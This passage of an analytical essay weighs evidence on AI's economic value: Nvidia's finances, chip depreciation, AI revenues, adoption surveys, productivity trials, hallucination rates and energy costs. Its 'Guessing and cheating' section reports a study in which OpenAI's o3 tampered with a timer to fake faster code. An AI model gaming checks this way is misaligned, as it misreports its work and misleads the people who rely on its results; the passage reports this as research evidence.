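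George Noble, a former Fidelity fund manager, compared these arrangements with Cisco's in the 1990s. Cisco helped telephone companies finance purchases of its equipment, and suffered when the boom ended. Nvidia replied that its guarantees cover specific obligations, not whole projects, and that its financing partners are independent institutions. Kress told analysts that deciding which customers' data centres to finance takes "a lot of work".

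The accounts that NVIDIA (2026) published in August contain a less noticed sign of strain. Customers owed the company $63.1 billion at the end of July, up from about $41 billion three months earlier. That equals 60 days of sales, compared with 45 in April. Partly for this reason, Nvidia's operations brought in $24 billion of cash that quarter, less than half the previous quarter's amount, although its profit rose. Customers may be paying more slowly, but a rush of shipments at the end of the quarter would have the same effect.

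### Borrowed money and the life of a chip

Many data centres are now financed with debt. Typically a developer sets up a separate company, which borrows most of the cost, buys the chips and leases them to an AI company. The rent repays the lenders. If the tenant stops paying, the lenders have to find another tenant or sell the chips, probably when other AI companies are in trouble too. Nvidia is encouraging this kind of lending. In August it announced partnerships with Apollo, BlackRock, Goldman Sachs and other financial firms to raise over $500 billion for AI infrastructure, though the parties had not yet signed final agreements.

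Start-ups rely on investors' money to pay for computing. Kress said in August that venture capital funding for AI had exceeded $400 billion in the first half of 2026, and that about 70% of such money goes on computing. That would be $280 billion, far more than Nvidia's sales in about the same six months. She presented this as evidence of strong demand, and the buyers clearly do have money. But a fall in the market could cut off their funding even while people still found AI useful.

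Lenders and shareholders both need to know how long a chip stays valuable. Companies spread the cost of a chip over its expected life, a practice called depreciation. A longer life means a smaller cost each year and a higher reported profit. Suppose that a cloud company buys $60 billion of chips, which earn $25 billion a year after running costs:

| | Three-year life | Six-year life |
|---|---|---|
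| Yearly depreciation | $20 billion | $10 billion |
| Reported profit in each of the first three years | $5 billion | $15 billion |
| Value left in the accounts after three years | nothing | $30 billion |

The company spends the same cash in both columns, but its reported profit is three times as high in the second. If the chips earn money for six years, total profit is $90 billion either way and only the timing differs. If they are worthless after three, the company in the second column has to write off $30 billion, which cuts its profit over those three years from the $45 billion it reported to $15 billion.

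Michael Burry, the investor who bet against US mortgages before the 2008 crisis, argued in late 2025 that the big cloud companies were making this mistake. Most of them assumed useful lives of five or six years, while Nvidia was releasing better chips every year or so. Kress replied that Nvidia's software keeps its older chips efficient for a long time. She has an obvious interest in saying so, and Nvidia's release schedule weakens her argument, because each new generation or upgrade makes the older chips less attractive. Nvidia plans one for 2027 and another for 2028, according to *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026).

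An old chip can still earn money if customers want more computing than the newest chips can supply. This excess demand has helped cloud companies during the shortage, but it would disappear in a glut, when they could least afford a write-off. Hedgeweek reports that some lenders already doubt GPUs will hold their value for the length of a loan.

Short-lived chips need replacing sooner, which is good for Nvidia's sales as long as customers can afford replacements. How customers depreciate their chips doesn't affect Nvidia's own profits, but its future orders depend on whether those chips earn back their cost.

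### What AI companies earn

The money for these chips has to come eventually from people who pay to use AI. Anthropic's revenue rose to $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to a filing described in Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). The company made an operating loss of $567 million after a profit in the second quarter, and mainly blamed expensive short-term computing contracts. Its net loss was $23.3 billion, mostly from an accounting charge on convertible notes, a kind of debt that can turn into shares.

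Anthropic appears to make good money on each customer. It spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, mostly to develop new models, with less than a third going to serve customers (Downing 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). The growth rates in the later filing imply revenue of about $16 billion for the same months, or more than five dollars for each dollar of computing used to serve customers.

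Anthropic's future bills are the bigger worry. The company has promised to spend about $895 billion in coming years, mostly on computing and infrastructure. That equals 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. It can pay only if it keeps growing quickly, and its quarterly growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. That is still fast, but suppliers are already building for the years ahead.

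OpenAI's position looks less secure. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, said its annualised revenue was more than $20 billion at the end of 2025, but by December 2026 the company was reportedly behind its internal targets.

These revenues are strong evidence against the idea that AI has almost no real uses, since businesses don't usually raise their spending twelvefold in a year on a product that doesn't help them. But revenue can overstate how useful AI is, because some customers may be experimenting or afraid of being left behind. Others are start-ups that pay their AI bills with venture capital. Kress said in August that nearly 20 AI start-ups had annualised revenue above $1 billion, but part of one start-up's revenue may be another's investment money. Revenue can also understate AI's value, since many people use chatbots for free.

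Some of Nvidia's chips may also be reaching China despite US export restrictions. Zitron (2026), in *The NVIDIA Bubble*, a newsletter very hostile to the company, relays a Wall Street Journal report that a firm called Megaspeed helped send nearly $12 billion of chips there between March 2024 and June 2025. That would be about 6% of Nvidia's sales over the period. Culper Research, a short seller, alleges that the true share was 20% or more in fiscal 2026. Chinese demand for the chips may be real, but the US government could stop these sales.

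### Rival chips

AI companies could keep buying more computing and still buy less from Nvidia. Nvidia's best protection has been CUDA, the software that programmers use to run their code on its GPUs. Engineers have spent years writing and tuning programs for CUDA, and moving those programs to another company's chips takes time and often makes the programs slower.

The largest buyers can afford to design their own chips. Google has its TPUs, and Amazon, Meta and OpenAI have also designed chips. Anthropic joined them in August 2026 with plans for a chip to run its models (Martindale, 2026, *Anthropic co-designing custom AI inference chips to bypass costly Nvidia GPUs*). It also has contracts worth about $800 billion for TPUs and GPUs, so Nvidia will have to share the revenue from Anthropic's growth with Google.

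In November, Anthropic offered evidence that AI could reduce dependence on Nvidia's CUDA software. A slide for investors in its planned share sale showed that Claude had adapted an AI model to AMD's MI355X chips in about three days, according to IT之家's *Anthropic Claude仅用3天完成AI模型适配AMD GPU，英伟达CUDA护城河遇挑战* (2026). The work had previously taken up to 12 months. Downing (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude Mythos Preview cut AMD MI355X onboarding* that Claude wrote almost all the kernels, the small programs that tell a GPU how to do each calculation.

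The demonstration covered one model and one part of running it, processing the user's prompt. Generating the answer puts different demands on a chip, and training a new model across thousands of chips is harder still. Anthropic also benefits if Nvidia believes it could lose Anthropic as a customer, because that helps Anthropic negotiate a lower price. But programming is one of the things AI does best, so the method will probably work again.

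Nvidia's accounts don't yet show much damage from rivals. It kept 74.8% of its October-quarter revenue after production costs, and it probably couldn't charge so much if customers had a good alternative. It expects to keep 71–72% in the next quarter, but component costs are rising, so a small fall needn't mean that rivals are forcing its prices down. The slower growth in sales to the largest cloud companies is a likelier sign of competition, since they are the customers best able to design their own chips. Elliott thought AI would disappoint these companies, so it doubted that they would keep buying. They may instead buy less from Nvidia because AI has become good enough to help them switch to other chips.

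## What surveys, experiments and tests show about AI's uses

Surveys of AI use, like AI companies' revenue, can overstate how useful AI is. They are still the best way to measure how common AI use was when Elliott told its clients that AI had few real uses, and how far it has spread since.

### How many firms and workers use AI

Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks a large sample of businesses about AI. Until autumn 2025, it asked whether they had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services". Only about 5.5% said yes around the time of the letter, according to Albany CEO's *4.5% of Georgia Businesses are Currently Using AI, 6.2% Plan to Soon* (2024). Even among firms with at least 250 employees, the trend had reached only 7.8% by August 2024, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Is AI Use Increasing Among Small Businesses?* (2024). These figures suggest that Elliott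 described 2024 fairly.

That question missed many uses of AI, though. A bakery that used a chatbot to write its advertisements could truthfully answer no, because it didn't use AI to make bread. In November 2025 the bureau began asking about AI "in any of its business functions" instead. In October 2026 it replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" because of an executive order, according to *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026). The bureau now asks firms about "Super Intelligence" and explains that it used to be called AI.

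| Date | What the bureau asked about | Firms answering yes |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | AI in producing goods or services | 3.7% |
| Late summer 2024 | the same | about 5.5% |
| September 2025 | the same | 10% |
| Mid-November 2025 | AI in any business function | 17.3% |
| Early October 2026 | the same | 24.6% |
| 1 November 2026 | "Super Intelligence" in any business function | 25.0% |

The September 2025 figure comes from Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank. The later figures come from *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, the consultancy Kent Applied's table of the bureau's results.

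The new name made little difference to the answers, but the broader question introduced in 2025 raised the share about 1.7-fold, so 5.5% and 25% can't be compared directly. If it would have had the same effect in 2024, about 9.5% of firms were using AI somewhere in the business when Elliott wrote, and the share has since grown roughly 2.6-fold. This estimate is rough, but the rise from 17.3% to 24.6% in eleven months needs no adjustment.

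Workers report much more use of AI than firms do. Bick, Blandin and Deming's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* tracks a national U.S. survey that asks employed adults, "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" In the third quarter of 2024, when Elliott's letter came out, 33% said yes, rising to 45% by the second quarter of 2026. This is evidence against Elliott's claim that AI has few uses, although many of these workers may have been using it to write notes and reports, which Elliott excepted from that claim.

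The two surveys differ mainly because one counts firms and the other counts people. If an economy had nine firms of 5 employees and one firm of 55, and only 40 people at the big firm used AI, then 10% of firms would use AI, 40% of workers would use it, and 55% of workers would have an employer that uses it. Employment in the real economy is even more concentrated in large firms. Those with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% of American firms but employ 56% of the workers, according to Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note. These firms are also the most likely to use AI, and about 41% of them did in October 2026.

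Allen also suggests some smaller reasons. About a tenth of the people who answer the Census survey for their firms don't know whether the firm uses AI. Executives may feel pressure to say that their firms use it. In a November 2025 survey of executives, firms that used AI employed 78% of the workforce.

Most of this use is light. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) found that fewer than 3% of job tasks were ones for which more than half of the workers who do them use AI. Among firms that use AI, 57% do so in three or fewer business functions, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper. Workers most often used AI for writing, analysing documents and searching for information, which is similar to Elliott's own list.

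But a wider range of workers use AI than that list suggests. Almost half of laundry and dry-cleaning workers use it on the job, about twice the share researchers had predicted from the nature of the work. So do 71% of special education teachers.

### Experiments with programmers and support staff

In early 2025, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tested whether AI makes programmers faster. Sixteen experienced programmers who worked on large open-source projects listed 246 tasks from their real work, each an hour or two long. METR then decided at random whether they could use AI on each task, so that it could compare similar work done with and without AI.

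The tasks took 19% longer with AI. In a review of evidence on AI coding tools, Dubach reports a confidence interval (the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data) of 2% to 39% longer. Afterwards, the programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster.

Coding was one of the few uses of AI that Elliott had accepted, so on this evidence Elliott's letter overestimated AI. However, the trial was small, and the programmers knew their projects very well, so AI could help them less. The tools it tested are also now nearly two years old.

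METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 programmers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. The returning programmers took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new recruits took 4% less (15% less to 9% more), so neither result rules out a slowdown.

But METR (2026) does not trust these numbers, because many programmers refused to join a study that would make them work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged others. Of those who did join, 30–50% held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. The missing people and tasks were probably the ones for which AI helped most, so the true gain is probably larger than the trial found. METR thinks programmers were getting more from AI in early 2026 than a year before, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" of how much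 more, as quoted in Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower*.

Later evidence on coding is more favourable but comes from weaker methods. When METR (2026) surveyed technical workers, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI and producing work worth 1.4 to 2 times as much. METR's staff gave the lowest value estimates of any group, perhaps because they remembered how wrong the programmers in the first trial had been. Epoch AI, a research group, examined the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. On a small but growing share of days, a contributor produced work that would have taken an experienced programmer more than 24 hours without AI. But AI models estimated those times, and the people who build a coding tool are not typical users of it.

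The best-known study of another occupation is *Generative AI at Work* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond. They followed 5,172 customer-support agents at a software company that introduced an AI assistant in stages. The assistant suggested replies during chats with customers. Some agents got it months before others, so the economists could compare the two groups over the same period.

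Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems an hour on average. Newer and less skilled agents gained most, while the best ones became only slightly faster and their quality fell a little. With so many agents, the result is unlikely to be due to chance. It is less certain that other companies would see the same gain. The company also decided who got the assistant first, rather than choosing at random. The three economists circulated a first version in April 2023, so good evidence for a use missing from Elliott's list existed 16 months before its letter became public.

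### Why the whole economy shows so little

Even if AI makes support agents 15% more productive, most executives have not seen it affect productivity across their own firms. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Although 69% of the firms used AI, nine in ten executives said it had not affected productivity or employment over the past three years. The executives expected it to raise productivity by an average of 1.4% over the next three years, or about half a per cent a year.

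The simplest explanation is that people still do most of their work without AI. In spring 2026, American workers used it for 6.3% of their working hours, according to the FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, which uses the worker survey cited above. A 15% gain on 6.3% of all work raises total output by just under 1%.

The workers thought that AI saved them 2.2% of their hours, up from 1.6% in the third quarter of 2024. If they are right and their employers turned all the saved time into extra output, AI would have added about a third of a percentage point a year to productivity growth. Official productivity growth often changes by more than that from year to year for other reasons, so economists would struggle to pick out the effect. METR's first trial is a reason to suspect that workers overestimate the time they save.

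Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, offers another explanation. Researchers usually study narrow, well-defined tasks, and they often train people to use the tool. In an ordinary office, workers choose whether to use AI, may not know how to use it well, and may use it for unimportant tasks. Speeding up one step also may not speed up the whole process. If a programmer writes code in half the time but a colleague takes just as long as before to review it, the customer may not get the product any sooner.

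Earlier technologies spread slowly too. Goldschlag notes that electricity took 20 years to go from 9% to 53% of the power used in American manufacturing. The share of American workers using computers took 13 years to double from about 25%. Elliott was right that AI had not yet delivered the promised gain in 2024, and the aggregate evidence from 2026 still shows only a small one. But one would also expect a small gain after two or three years from a technology that later turned out to be important.

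### Mathematics and weather forecasting

Surveys are a poor measure of AI's most advanced abilities, because few firms need those abilities. In July 2025, a version of Google's Gemini solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading maths contest for school pupils, within the contestants' time limit. The contest's graders gave it 35 out of 42 points, enough for a gold medal, according to Google DeepMind's *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (2025).

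Elliott said that many uses of AI would never "actually work right". Gemini did work right on contest problems written to challenge the world's best young mathematicians. But this doesn't show that its ability has a profitable use, because nobody buys answers to contest problems and the score doesn't measure the cost of the computing.

Weather forecasting is closer to a cost-effective use. In February 2025 the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which supplies national weather services, began running an AI model every day alongside its conventional one. The conventional model uses the laws of physics to calculate how the atmosphere will move, whereas the AI model learned from decades of past weather. According to the centre's *ECMWF's AI forecasts become operational* (2025), the AI model was up to 20% better on some measures and used about 1,000 times less energy to make a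 forecast.

For this use, the centre's experience contradicts "never" on both accuracy and energy, and the forecasts are a routine service that people rely on. The AI model can't replace the whole system, because it still needs the conventional model to work out the present state of the atmosphere from observations. It is also a different kind of AI from a chatbot, so its success is little evidence of whether chatbots earn back their cost.

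### Guessing and cheating

Elliott also expected some uses to fail because people could not trust them. One reason for distrust is that a model may make up an answer when it lacks the correct one. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's smaller models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions that are hard for models.

| Response | o4-mini (April 2025) | GPT-5-thinking-mini (August 2025) |
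|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong answer | 75% | 26% |
| Declined to answer | 1% | 52% |

The older model got slightly more questions right but almost three times as many wrong. It guessed on nearly all the questions it couldn't answer correctly, while the newer one guessed on about a third of them. That difference could decide whether the model is worth using for a law firm or a hospital. OpenAI blamed the way developers score their models, saying that most tests give no credit for answering "I don't know", so a model that always guesses scores higher. Both models would make fewer errors on easier questions.

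An AI agent, which carries out a task in many steps with little supervision, can also cheat, for example by faking a result. METR reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's o3, when asked to make a program run faster, sometimes tampered with the timer instead. o3 cheated in about 30% of runs on one set of research tasks, but in under 1% on a larger set of software tasks. METR thought the main reason for the difference was that o3 could see how the research tasks were scored. Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude 4* (2025) that its new models were 65% less likely than Claude Sonnet 3.7 to take such shortcuts, on tasks that especially invite them.

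These comparisons are evidence against the idea that AI will never be trustworthy enough, since developers made both faults much rarer from one model to the next. They also show that Elliott still had good reason to worry about trust a year after its letter. For now, AI is easiest to use where somebody can check its work with little effort. Programmers can do this by running the code, but patients can't easily test a diagnosis.

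### Price and electricity

The price of a given level of AI performance has fallen sharply. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* tracked the cheapest model that could match GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, on a broad multiple-choice exam. The price fell from $20 per million tokens (words or pieces of words) in November 2022 to 7 cents in October 2024, a drop of more than 99%. Much of that drop came before Elliott's letter, so it was already risky to predict that uses of AI were "never going to be cost-efficient".

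Customers don't necessarily spend less when the price of older AI abilities falls. They tend to move to newer, more expensive models, and an agent working for hours can use millions of tokens on a single job. Lower prices make more uses affordable, but they don't guarantee that the newest abilities are worth their cost.

Google's own study, *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (2025), found that the median text prompt to the company's Gemini app used 0.24 watt-hours, 33 times less than a year earlier. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity for 400 such prompts costs about one cent. This excludes the energy for training the model, and the median doesn't show the energy used for video or long agent runs, which need far more. Still, an ordinary text question seems unlikely to take too much energy to be worthwhile.

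Data centres' total electricity use is still rising. The International Energy Agency estimated in *Energy and AI* (2025) that they used 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, about 1.5% of the world's electricity, and expected their consumption to more than double by 2030, to just under 3% of the world's electricity. These figures include work such as storing photographs and streaming films, but the agency named AI as the most important cause of the growth. Short text questions account for very little of the total, since a billion of Google's median prompts a day for a year would use about 0.02% of what data centres used in 2024.

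Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* estimates that data centres used 4.4% of US electricity in 2023 and projects that they will use 6.7% to 12% by 2028. The burden is also uneven, so a region with many data centres can run short of power even if each AI answer uses very little. Elliott's concern about energy is therefore a more convincing reason to expect limits on how fast companies can build data centres than to expect that AI's uses would never pay.
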